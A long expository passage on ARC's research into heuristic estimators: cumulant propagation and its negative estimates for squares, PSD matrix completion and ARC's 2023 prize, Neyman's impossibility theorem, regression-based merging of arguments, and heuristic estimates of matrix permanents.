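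The savings are much greater in large circuits. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 variances and covariances, 167 million third-order cumulants and 42 billion fourth-order ones. Full covariance propagation takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates, while the sparse version takes time proportional to the number of gates plus the number of listed pairs. For higher orders, the product rule sums over exponentially many ways of dividing S, but most terms contain an untracked cumulant and are therefore zero, so the running time can be kept to roughly the square of the list's length.

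MacLeod and colleagues see this kind of decomposition as a form of explanation, since a product has its expected value because the terms add up to it. They hope that most terms will be negligible, which would make the explanation short. They also extend the decomposition from products to arbitrary functions by comparing the average of f(X, Y) when X and Y vary together with its average when they vary independently. The extended version does not generally satisfy Cov(cX, Y) = c Cov(X, Y), one of the identities that make cumulants easy to propagate through a circuit.

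### Which properties it has, and how well it works

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has all the properties they proposed in 2022 except respect for proofs. Constants keep their values, and the sum rule makes the estimates linear. Arguments combine by union, so their order and repetition don't matter. Adding an item to the list doesn't change the estimate if the calculation of the output never uses that item. If no argument leads the algorithm to a nonzero covariance between X and Y, it estimates E[XY] as E[X]E[Y].

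The estimates do not respect proofs, partly because they depend on how we write the circuit. If the circuit for z⁶ computes z² at three separate nodes instead of using q three times, covariance propagation gives 1 rather than 7. Because z has mean 0, the method sets the covariance between any two of these nodes to zero, even though it is easy to prove that the nodes are equal. The method can also give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

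It is hard to show in general that covariance propagation is better than mean propagation, or even than always guessing 0. Christiano and colleagues note that it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than guessing 0. For z⁶ − 15z², the true average is 15 − 15 = 0. Mean propagation also gives 0, but only because it wrongly estimates both powers as 0. Covariance propagation correctly estimates z² as 1 but estimates z⁶ as 7 instead of 15, which gives 7 − 15 = −8. Tracking cumulants up to fourth order brings the estimate back to 0.

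Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found its estimates often much more reasonable than those of mean propagation. They also say that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve the estimates, though this took more computation, but they did not publish the experiments. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have since tested a refined version of cumulant propagation on random neural networks and published its errors by cumulant order in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

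## Why does cumulant propagation give impossible answers, and can it be repaired?

Cumulant propagation can estimate that the square of a real number has a negative average, even though such a square is never negative. This can happen because it sets every cumulant it isn't tracking to zero, and zero may be incompatible with the values it is tracking. In 2022, ARC's main research priority for formalising the presumption of independence was finding an algorithm without this fault.

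### A missing covariance

Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables. X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9. The argument doesn't list the pair (X, Z), so their covariance c is untracked. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2c = −1.2 + 2c.

Cumulant propagation sets c to 0 and returns −1.2.

Two variables that both follow Y this closely can't be uncorrelated. We can find the possible values of c by writing X = 0.9Y + U and Z = 0.9Y + V, where U and V are uncorrelated with Y. U and V each have variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Then c = 0.81 + Cov(U, V), and Cov(U, V) must lie between −0.19 and 0.19. So c is between 0.62 and 1, and the average of the square is between 0.04 and 0.8.

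If we presume that U and V are uncorrelated, we get c = 0.81 and an estimate of 0.42, which is also the maximum-entropy answer. So the presumption of independence works here if we apply it to what remains of X and Z after allowing for Y, as Tao's advanced heuristic recommends, whereas cumulant propagation applies it to X and Z themselves. There is a Gaussian distribution with covariances 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, and under it the average of the square of any polynomial in X, Y and Z is at least 0.

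The error grows with the number of variables. Suppose y₁, ..., y₅ have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and the other covariances are untracked. Setting the untracked covariances to zero gives y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ an estimated variance of 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. The maximum-entropy rule multiplies the covariances along the chain, so variables k places apart have covariance 0.9^k, and the estimate is about 1.06. For the same alternating sum with 100 variables, the two estimates are −78.2 and about 5.8.

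### A missing sixth cumulant

The same thing can happen with a single variable. Suppose we track the cumulants of X up to the fifth. Its variance is 1, its fourth cumulant is 100, and the rest are zero. By the partition formula,

E[X⁴] = 3 + 100 = 103.

If we set the untracked sixth cumulant to zero, then

E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The 2022 paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100, the fourth cumulant, in place of E[X⁴].)

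The sixth cumulant has to be far above zero. For any distribution, E[X⁴]² is at most E[X²] × E[X⁶]. Here E[X²] = 1 and E[X⁴] = 103, so E[X⁶] is at least 103² = 10,609 and the sixth cumulant is at least 9,094. A variable that equals √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and 0 otherwise, matches all the tracked cumulants and has a sixth cumulant of exactly 9,094.

Maximum entropy doesn't help this time, because no distribution with the tracked cumulants has the greatest entropy. Of all distributions with variance 1, the Gaussian has the most entropy, but its fourth cumulant is 0. Suppose we take a Gaussian and, one time in a million, replace its value with something close to 100 or −100. This adds 10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ = 100 to the fourth moment but only 0.01 to the variance. Using values near ±1,000 one time in ten billion also adds 100 to the fourth moment, but only 0.0001 to the variance. By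 making the replacement values rarer and larger, with small adjustments to keep the tracked cumulants exact, we can bring the entropy as close as we like to the Gaussian's. We can never reach it, because only the Gaussian has that much entropy. As we get closer, the sixth moment grows without bound. The rare values add a million to it in the first example and a hundred million in the second.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether infinity is a reasonable best guess for the sixth cumulant, but they don't think a useful algorithm could be based on it. A maximum-entropy distribution also exists if we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables, but not the joint cumulant of all six. This distribution determines E[X₁X₂...X₆], but they know of no way to approximate that value in polynomial time.

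### Sums of squares as a test

A sum-of-squares proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Such proofs are easy to check and are central to the theory of approximately solving constraint problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore use them to test whether an estimator respects proofs. They think finding an estimator that passes would be a major step towards formalising the presumption of independence in general.

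The test also applies to circuits that work on bits. An output bit C is 0 or 1, so C = C² and 1 − C = (1 − C)². An estimator that gives C a probability below 0 or above 1 therefore gives one of these squares a negative average. Cumulant propagation produces such probabilities when it treats Boolean circuits as arithmetic ones, and Christiano and colleagues believe this fault is closely connected to its negative averages for squares.

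### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to return 0 whenever the estimate for a square is negative. In the first example, 0 is still an impossible answer, since the true average is at least 0.04. The repair also discards information, because the chains of 5 and 100 variables would both get 0. And it breaks linearity. The identity

(X − 2Y + Z)² + (X + 2Y + Z)² = 2(X + Z)² + 8Y²

holds for all X, Y and Z. With c = 0, the estimates for the left side are −1.2 and 13.2, and those for the right side are 4 and 8, so both sides total 12. If we change −1.2 to 0, the left side becomes 13.2.

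Ignoring the arguments that led to an impossible answer can make the estimate worse. Without the two covariances of 0.9, the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6, which is further from the possible range than −1.2 was. As another example, suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0 and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. These covariances are a good initial reason to estimate E[ABCD] at 1. An estimator that returned 0 to be safe would ignore that reason, and Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, suspect that it would end up having to ignore nearly everything.

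Tracking every covariance solves the problem for variances. The Gaussian version of covariance propagation gives each new node the covariances it would have if the earlier nodes were jointly Gaussian. Some distribution therefore has all these covariances, so no weighted sum of nodes can get a negative variance. But tracking every covariance is slow. Suppose n independent Gaussian inputs z pass through two linear layers of a network, y = Az and then x = By. The covariances of y are the entries of AAᵀ (A times its transpose). Calculating all of them takes about n³ operations by the ordinary method and n^2.37 by the fastest known methods. If we track only about n of them, we can estimate the variances of all the outputs x in about n² operations.

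The sparse estimate can be very good, for instance if each row of A is a slightly rotated copy of the row before, so that covariances fade quickly with distance. But each output variance is a sum of n³ terms, and the sparse method adds about n² of them and treats the rest as zero. A variance can't be negative, so if the partial sum is negative, the terms left out must have a positive total. Returning 0 would mean assuming that they exactly cancel the terms we calculated, which we have no reason to expect. Christiano and colleagues say that if no better estimate is possible, some of their optimism about heuristic estimators is misplaced. They acknowledge that some readers won't mind a polynomial slowdown, but for higher moments the only repair they know of takes exponential time. The same difficulty arises when we add only some of the terms of a matrix permanent.

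The remaining option is to fill in the missing covariances by maximum entropy. For a chain, we can do this in linear time without writing them out. We add the variables one at a time and keep only the variance of the running total and its covariance with the latest variable. The total's covariance with the next variable is 0.9 times its covariance with the latest one, which is all we need to update both numbers. For the alternating sum of five variables, the variance after each step is 1, 0.2, 1.02, 0.382 and 1.056. The same approach works whenever the tracked pairs form a tree.

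Loops make it harder. A matrix of covariances is positive semidefinite (PSD) if it gives every weighted sum of the variables a variance of at least 0. A PSD completion is a way of filling in the missing entries so that the whole matrix has this property. Suppose four variables with variance 1 form a loop, with covariances 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 between neighbours. Each pair is possible by itself, but there is no PSD completion, because

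√2(X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄²) − 2(X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ + X₃X₄ − X₄X₁)

equals √2(X₁ − (X₂ − X₄)/√2)² + √2(X₃ − (X₂ + X₄)/√2)², and the tracked values give it an average of 4√2 − 7.2, or about −1.54.

This can't happen if every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut, meaning a tracked pair of variables that aren't next to each other on the loop. Mathematicians call such a pattern chordal. A chordal pattern has a PSD completion whenever each fully tracked group of variables is consistent by itself. *Gram-like matrix preserving extensions and completions of noncommutative polynomials* (2025) proves the related result that chordal patterns are exactly the ones that always allow a certain kind of polynomial to be completed to a sum of squares.

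Without shortcuts, we can't fill each gap separately. *A stronger Sylvester's criterion for positive semidefinite matrices* (2025) works through a case with five variables and three missing entries, two of which must be chosen together from the region where two ellipses overlap. If completions exist in which no weighted sum has zero variance, the maximum-entropy choice is the one with the largest determinant, which *Matrix Completion and Decomposition in Phase Bounded Cones* (2024) calls the central completion. Its inverse has a zero wherever the original matrix had a gap, so for Gaussian variables, each untracked pair is independent given all the other variables.

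### The matrix completion prize

In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems that arose from the two-layer example.

1. Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, decide in time Õ(nm) whether it has a PSD completion.
2. Given an n × n matrix A and a choice of m entries of AAᵀ, with m at least proportional to n, find in time Õ(nm) some PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those entries.

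The symbol Õ means that the running time may also include powers of the logarithms of n, the largest entry and the precision 1/ε. ARC allowed a small error by counting a matrix as PSD if all its eigenvalues were at least −ε. Calculating one entry of AAᵀ takes about n operations, so calculating m of them takes about nm. ARC was therefore asking for a repair that takes little longer than calculating the tracked covariances. It would also have paid for a proof, under any hardness assumption in the literature, that no such algorithm exists.

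In the second problem, a completion exists because AAᵀ is one, but calculating all of AAᵀ takes too long. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *prizes for matrix completion problems* suggested calculating some extra entries to make the pattern chordal. This would work if about m extra entries were always enough. The participant suspected that the idea was too good to be true, and it does fail for a typical random pattern in which each variable has three tracked partners, because any chordal pattern containing it has on the order of n² pairs.

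Someone else in the discussion claimed that the first problem was NP-hard, citing a theorem about completions of limited rank, but withdrew the claim because ARC's problem has no limit on rank. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) has since strengthened theorems of that kind by proving that finding a PSD completion is NP-hard even if we allow small errors and a rank several times larger than necessary. This doesn't settle ARC's problem either. Without a limit on rank, the possible completions form a convex set, which standard semidefinite programming methods can search, though not in time Õ(nm).

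No one submitted a complete solution. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, three entries earned $500 each. Elad Hazan solved a related problem, and Shalev Ben-David found a reduction to computing the γ₂ norm, which measures how large the factors' rows and columns must be when we write a matrix as a product of two others. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos argued that logarithmic dependence on the precision would be hard to achieve. They considered the case where zero is the natural value for every gap, which requires deciding whether a sparse matrix has a negative eigenvalue. The obvious fast methods only multiply the matrix by vectors, and the number of multiplications they need grows like a power of 1/ε. Bagchi and Stavrianos said that this suggests the problem is hard but doesn't prove it.

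ARC came to a similar view. Its best guess was that an algorithm whose running time grew like a power of 1/ε was possible, but that even this would be challenging. Soon afterwards, Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, presented algorithms of this kind. For the first problem, the running time is

Õ(min(nm/ε, m/ε^1.5)).

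The algorithm looks for an expression like the one for the four-variable loop above, a sum of squares that uses only tracked pairs but has a negative average. If it finds one, no completion exists. For the second problem, Angell's algorithm always returns a PSD matrix, and ε limits how far that matrix may differ from the given entries. The algorithm takes time at most about (n² + nm)/ε².

For a fixed, moderate ε, these times are within the limit ARC set. But in the first problem, each further decimal digit of precision multiplies the time bound by between 10 and 32, whereas under the logarithmic dependence ARC wanted, each digit would add relatively little. Since then, no one appears to have published an algorithm with that dependence or a proof that none exists.

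ARC relaxed its requirements instead. In early 2023, it wanted the estimate of vᵀAAᵀv, the variance of the sum with weights v, to be at least 0 for every v at once. It now asks only that the estimate be at least 0 for a given v once the estimator has received a proof for that v. ARC had already relaxed a more general version of the original requirement in the same way, after Eric Neyman showed that it was too strong.

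In the example with X, Y and Z, the estimator may start with c = 0. A proof that (X − 2Y + Z)² is never negative then forces it to raise c to at least 0.6. If it stops there, its estimate for (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is −0.04, and it needs a second proof to raise c to 0.62, the lowest possible value. An estimator that always made the smallest change would end up at the edge of the possible range, not near the maximum-entropy value of 0.81. Christiano and colleagues had raised a similar objection to cutting estimates off at zero, and ARC's announcement doesn't cover how a better estimator would set c.

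ARC's later algorithms use a different standard for deciding what to leave out. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes estimators, including a new form of cumulant propagation, that alternate between doing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result. They drop the terms that matter least to the final estimate relative to the computation needed to keep them. ARC judges these estimators by their mean squared error over random problems, and an estimator with a low mean squared error can still return a negative number for a particular square.

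## Can the desired properties hold together?

An estimator can be linear and also respect proofs. Neyman constructed an efficient algorithm with both properties for circuits, but also proved that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can have both and keep every estimated probability between 0 and 1. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for estimators whose errors are unpredictable over a chosen distribution of problems. They proved that there is one obstacle to this approach, conjectured others, and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed.

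### An algorithm with both properties

In these results, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, which here includes the arguments. Without this limit, the properties would not conflict, because an estimator could run the circuit on every possible input and return the exact probability, which is linear, agrees with every proof and lies between 0 and 1.

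Neyman's algorithm has four steps.

1. Check each argument, and keep those that are valid proofs of linear inequalities between the probabilities of circuits.
2. Add the equations that linearity requires between circuits made from the same original by fixing input bits.
3. Find one number for each circuit mentioned in the proofs, so that all the inequalities and equations hold. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, does this in polynomial time. A solution exists because the true probabilities are one.
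4. Extend these numbers to other circuits. Each set of fixed bits that appears in the proofs gets a weight, and the predicted output on an input is the sum of the weights of the sets that match it. The algorithm chooses weights that reproduce the numbers from step 3, and estimates a circuit's probability as the average prediction over its inputs.

Step 3 ensures respect for proofs, and the averaging in step 4 ensures linearity. The algorithm calculates the average directly from the weights, without listing the 2^n inputs. It treats even an exact copy of a circuit as a separate circuit until it receives a proof that the two have the same probability.

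Suppose we give the algorithm three proofs about the circuit z1 AND z2: that it outputs 1 with probability 1/4, that it outputs 0 whenever z1 is 0, and that it outputs 0 whenever z2 is 0. The algorithm gives every input a weight of 3/4, then subtracts 1/2 if z1 is 0 and another 1/2 if z2 is 0.

| z1 | z2 | True output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
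| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The predictions average 1/4 over all four inputs, 0 over the two inputs whose first bit is 0, and 0 over the two whose second bit is 0, as the proofs require. But the prediction for (0, 0) is negative. If we add a proof that the output on (0, 0) is at least 0, the predictions for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become t, −t, −t and 1 + t, for some t ≥ 0. Unless t is 0, the predictions for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are then negative, so we need further proofs that the outputs on those inputs are at least 0.

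We can't avoid this by supplying a single proof that every circuit's probability is between 0 and 1, because respect for proofs covers one stated inequality at a time. Each circuit and each input therefore needs its own argument.

### Adding bounds of 0 and 1

Suppose the estimator also has 0–1 boundedness, so all its estimates lie between 0 and 1 even without a proof. In the example, the two predictions with z1 = 0 average 0 and neither is negative, so both are 0, and the same is true of the two with z2 = 0. Since the overall average is 1/4, the last prediction must be 1, so the three original proofs make the estimator exactly right on every input.

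Neyman uses the same reasoning on formulas whose solutions are hard to count. Let F be a circuit made of k clauses, each with three different variables, where extra input bits (the NOT bits) decide which variables are negated in each clause. Whatever values the variables have, random NOT bits satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, independently of the others. This is a short proof that F outputs 1 with probability (7/8)^k. For each of the eight settings of a clause's three NOT bits, one setting of its three variables makes the clause fail. There is also a short proof that F always outputs 0 when those six bits are fixed this way.

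Now suppose an estimator with all three properties receives these 8k + 1 proofs.

- If F outputs 0 on some input, one of the clauses fails, so the input belongs to one of the 8k groups covered by the proofs. The estimates in that group average 0 and none is negative, so they are all 0.
- If F outputs 1, the estimate is at most 1. But the estimates over all inputs average (7/8)^k, which is the true proportion of 1s, so each of these estimates must be exactly 1.

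The estimator is therefore right on every input. If we fix the NOT bits to match a particular formula, linearity makes the estimate equal the exact fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Multiplying this fraction by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, gives the number of solutions. For a formula with 100 clauses, this takes only 801 short proofs, and none of them is about how many solutions that formula has.

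An efficient estimator with all three properties would thus let us count solutions efficiently, which would imply P = PP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, and PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The theorem assumes that the two classes differ, as theorists believe.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. The algorithm above has all but 0–1 boundedness. An estimator that always returns 1/2 is linear and bounded but does not use the proofs. To get the other two properties without linearity, we can add bounds of 0 and 1 in step 3, keep the resulting numbers for the circuits mentioned in the proofs, and return 1/2 for all others.

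The theorem also rules out a stronger form of respect for proofs, in which one general proof constrains infinitely many estimates, because that form would include 0–1 boundedness. ARC later adopted a weaker requirement, with a separate proof for each case, which avoids the conflict.

### Choosing between consistent estimates

The proofs usually leave many solutions in step 3, and linear programming returns one of them. Neyman considers taking the centre of mass of the region of solutions instead, which is less arbitrary. We can approximate this point efficiently by sampling from the region.

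If we know only that the probabilities of three circuits are between 0 and 1, the region of possible values is a cube, and the rule estimates each probability at 1/2. Now we add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three of them do. Its probability is at most the smallest of the three, and at least their sum minus 2. These bounds hold for any three circuits, so they give no information about these particular ones. Yet adding them raises the estimate for each of the three circuits from 1/2 to 14/25.

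This happens because the fourth probability adds a dimension to the region. Its range is widest when the other three probabilities are around 2/3, so those combinations take up more of the volume. The rule also estimates the fourth probability at 1/5, whereas the presumption of independence would give 1/8. An estimator can therefore satisfy linearity and respect for proofs without satisfying either of the two informal properties, indifference to irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence.

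### Accuracy over a distribution

The principle of unpredictable errors was meant to exclude such estimators. Because iterated estimation and error orthogonality were hard to use, Christiano and colleagues tried accuracy properties instead, which use true averages over a distribution of expressions Y. Let X be a predictor, meaning some quantity that we can calculate from Y's definition. An estimator f is X-accurate over the distribution if

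E[(Y − f)X] = 0.

If X is the constant 1, this means f is right on average, and if X is f itself, it means f is self-accurate. An estimator that is accurate for every predictor in a set is multiaccurate. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's theorem guarantees this property for a class of tests.

For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator f = 3b has the right average, 0. It is also self-accurate, because its error 2a is uncorrelated with 3b. But it isn't a-accurate, because E[2a × a] = 2, so we could improve it by adding a multiple of a. The estimator 6b isn't self-accurate, and halving it would improve it.

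Accuracy always has this connection with improvement. If we add cX to f, the mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c E[(Y − f)X] + c² E[X²].

The best choice is c = E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²], which is zero exactly when f is X-accurate. So an estimator is X-accurate when adding a multiple of X cannot improve it.

This suggests a way to merge arguments. Suppose m arguments lead to the estimates X₁, ..., X_m. Least-squares regression finds the combination β₁X₁ + ... + β_mX_m with the smallest mean squared error. No multiple of any X_i can improve it, so it is accurate for all of them, and it is the only linear combination that is. It is also self-accurate, since adding a multiple of itself only produces another combination of the same kind. To find the weights, we solve the m equations

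β₁ E[X₁X_i] + ... + β_m E[X_mX_i] = E[YX_i].

We therefore need to know how strongly each pair of estimates is related, and calculating this may be very hard.

### Merging two partial sums

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on the expected product of n Gaussian variables with mean 0 and known covariances, since products are the main difficulty in estimating arithmetic circuits. Isserlis's theorem of 1918 gives the exact answer:

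E[Z₁Z₂...Zₙ] = Σ Π Cov(Z_i, Z_j).

The sum runs over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, and each product runs over the pairs (i, j) in one such pairing. For four variables, writing C_ij for the covariance of Z_i and Z_j, the answer is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

If n is odd, the answer is 0. The sum has about 655 million terms for 20 variables and about 3 × 10²³ for 40. Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of the covariance matrix. Calculating it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

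A natural heuristic estimate adds up only some of the terms, though it can still include very many. If we divide 40 variables into ten groups of four and allow pairs only within a group, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings, but we can get their sum by multiplying ten sums of three terms each. Christiano and colleagues study all the partial sums that we can build by multiplying sums over separate groups of variables and adding sums that have no pairing in common.

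For the distribution, they draw each covariance between different variables independently from a standard Gaussian. They make the variances, which don't affect the answer, large enough to give a valid covariance matrix. The terms for two different pairings are then uncorrelated, because at least one covariance appears in only one of them. Each term has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected product of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

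By itself, any partial sum is self-accurate and right on average. But suppose one argument gives us the sum of the first two terms in the four-variable formula and another gives the sum of the last two. Adding the sums counts the middle term twice. The regression merge is 2/3 of their total, which gives the three terms weights of 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. In general, if the two sums have s and t pairings, with m in common, their weights are

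t(s − m)/(st − m²) and s(t − m)/(st − m²).

We can easily calculate s and t from how the sums are built, but Christiano and colleagues prove that finding m is #P-hard. They start from a 3-SAT formula and assign four Gaussian variables to each place where a logical variable appears. Two of the ways to pair those four Gaussians represent "true" and "false".

The first partial sum contains the pairings in which each logical variable has the same value everywhere it appears, so there is one such pairing for each assignment. The second contains the pairings that satisfy every clause, even if a variable is true in one clause and false in another. Both sums are easy to calculate, because the first is a product with one factor per variable and the second is a product with one factor per clause. The pairings in both sums correspond exactly to the assignments that satisfy the formula, so finding m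 means counting the formula's solutions.

This theorem concerns only linear merges. A more complicated way of combining the two sums might be accurate even if we don't know m. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can take two such sums and produce an efficiently computable merge that is right on average, self-accurate and accurate for both.

They also conjecture that no efficient heuristic estimator can be self-accurate and accurate for all such sums. This is a stronger claim, because the argument for each sum could include advice on how to merge it with others. They believe it because an estimator would seem to need separate advice for every pair of sums.

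### Approximate merges

An approximate merge is easier. Christiano and colleagues call f approximately X-accurate, with tolerance ε, if

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² E[X²] E[f²].

The best correction from adding a multiple of X has a root-mean-square size at most ε times that of f.

The algorithm estimates the overlap between two partial sums by picking random pairings from one and checking what fraction belong to the other. It then uses these estimates in the regression. Sampling random covariance matrices instead would be impractical because, with 40 variables, the square of even a single term has mean 1 but variance 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion.

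They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting merge is approximately self-accurate and approximately accurate for all m sums. The expected number of samples is at most of order

m²(m² + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²σ⁴),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of correlations between the sums. For two sums with equally many pairings, σ is the fraction of pairings that they do not share. If they share 99%, then 1/σ⁴ is 10⁸. If each has 59,049 pairings and they differ in only one, it is about 10¹⁹. The algorithm therefore takes polynomial time only when the sums do not overlap too closely, and we don't know σ in advance.

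Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would remove the dependence on σ and still be approximately accurate for each sum. But they expect it would sometimes lose self-accuracy. Self-accuracy matters because the definition of approximate accuracy allows larger errors when f itself is large, so an estimator consisting of enormous random noise could be approximately accurate for every X, but approximate self-accuracy excludes it. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve both kinds of approximate accuracy for all such sums.

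### Three estimates of a permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, and we can compute it efficiently. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Lance Fortnow discusses this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The result rules out polynomial-size arithmetic circuits for the exact permanent, but it doesn't settle how well we can approximate the permanent or estimate it heuristically.

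An n × n matrix has n! such products, so its permanent is n! times their average. Christiano and colleagues estimate that average by presuming independence in three ways:

- **Row estimate.** Choose an entry from each row independently, ignoring the rule about columns. The average product is the product of the row averages, so the estimate is 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5.
- **Column estimate.** Do the same with columns. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
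- **Whole-matrix estimate.** Choose every entry independently from the whole matrix. This gives 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

The row estimate is also the average permanent of all the matrices we can get by shuffling the entries within each row. In this example, half of those matrices have permanent 10 and half have 11.

Now let the distribution consist of matrices whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. The row and column estimates are each self-accurate and right on average. For a 2 × 2 matrix, their regression merge is 2/3 of their sum, or 2/3 × 22.5 = 15. This is further from 10 than any of the three estimates. To see why, call the entries a, b in the first row and c, d in the second. Then

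row estimate = (ad + bc)/2 + (ac + bd)/2

column estimate = (ad + bc)/2 + (ab + cd)/2.

Each estimate contains half of the permanent, ad + bc, and half of two irrelevant products. With Gaussian entries, the irrelevant products average zero, so it makes sense to add the estimates and shrink the total a little. But all the entries in our matrix are positive, so the irrelevant products increase the total.

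The whole-matrix estimate helps correct this. For 2 × 2 matrices, the regression merge of all three estimates is row + column − whole + 1/2, which gives 10.5 + 12 − 12.5 + 0.5 = 10.5. But subtracting the whole-matrix estimate can produce impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a matrix with an odd number of rows in which every entry is 0 except a single 1. The row and column estimates are both 0 and the whole-matrix estimate is positive, so the merge is negative. For a 3 × 3 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 100, the merge is about −2,450, whereas the true permanent is 0. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers barely changes the merge, so it can be negative even when every entry is positive.

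It is easy to prove that a matrix without negative entries has a permanent of at least 0, and an estimator should be able to use that proof. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural way to add this requirement while keeping the merge accurate. An artificial rule might work, such as returning a fixed number for every matrix without negative entries and adjusting the regression for the rest, but it would ignore all three estimates whenever the proof applies.

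### Multiplying instead of adding

For matrices with no negative entries, there is a more natural merge:

row estimate × column estimate / whole-matrix estimate.

We start with the whole-matrix estimate, 12.5. Accounting for the rule about rows multiplies it by 10.5/12.5, and accounting for the rule about columns multiplies it by 12/12.5. Applying both factors gives 10.08.

This merge relies on another presumption of independence. Suppose every entry is 0 or 1, and we choose n entries at random, possibly with repeats. Among the choices in which every chosen entry is 1, we presume that whether the entries are all in different rows is independent of whether they are all in different columns. This is the kind of conditional independence we would presume under Tao's advanced heuristic.

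In 2022 Christiano and colleagues had used the same method for Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a directed graph that visit each vertex once and return to the start. Each edge has a weight, a cycle's weight is the product of its edges' weights, and the goal is to estimate the total weight of all cycles. For a graph with n vertices, a simple estimate multiplies the number of possible cycles, (n − 1)!, by the nth power of the average edge weight. Because a cycle leaves each vertex once, a better estimate replaces that power with the product of the average weights of the edges leaving each vertex. Another does the same with the edges arriving at each vertex. These two better estimates can differ greatly and even have opposite signs. If all the weights are positive, the merged estimate is again their product divided by the simple estimate.

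In both problems, the simple estimate allows repeats, but a Hamiltonian cycle with three or more vertices never uses an edge twice, and a product in a permanent never uses an entry twice. For permanents, Christiano and colleagues correct this by basing the whole-matrix estimate on sets of n different entries. In our example, the six possible pairs of entries have an average product of 35/6, so the new estimate is 11.67 and the merged estimate becomes 10.8.

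| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Row | 10.5 |
| Column | 12 |
| Whole matrix | 12.5 |
| Regression merge of row and column | 15 |
| Regression merge of all three | 10.5 |
| Multiplicative merge | 10.08 |
| Multiplicative merge without repeats | 10.8 |
| True permanent | 10 |

The correction makes the estimate worse for this matrix, but over matrices of 0s and 1s it brings the merge closer to being self-accurate, without making it fully so. The original multiplicative merge is not self-accurate either, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which its estimates are even right on average.

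This merge may be undefined when the matrix has Gaussian entries. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2) has permanent −5, but its entries sum to 0, so the merge requires dividing by zero. The merge that seems most reasonable for positive matrices therefore fails the accuracy test. The merge that passes the test can give negative estimates.

### The choice of distribution

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to work as a formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors. In support, they proved that finding the regression weights is #P-hard, but only conjectured that other accurate merges are infeasible. For permanents, they found no natural merge that is both accurate and never negative for positive matrices, but this doesn't rule one out.

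They considered the arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation, and it would remain even if all the merges were easy to compute. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the entries are Gaussians with variance 1 but mean 2.5 instead of 0. The regression merge of the row and column estimates, now with a constant term, gives about 11.2 rather than 15. The matrix and the two arguments are unchanged, and we have no basis in them for choosing a distribution.

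A heuristic estimator is supposed to work from the expression and the arguments alone, so Christiano and colleagues wanted a property that does not depend on a background distribution. They thought it plausible that an estimator could satisfy some such property along with linearity and respect for proofs, and that these properties together would exclude unreasonable estimators. ARC's more recent estimators for random products do depend on a distribution.

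## Do existing theories already supply such an estimator?

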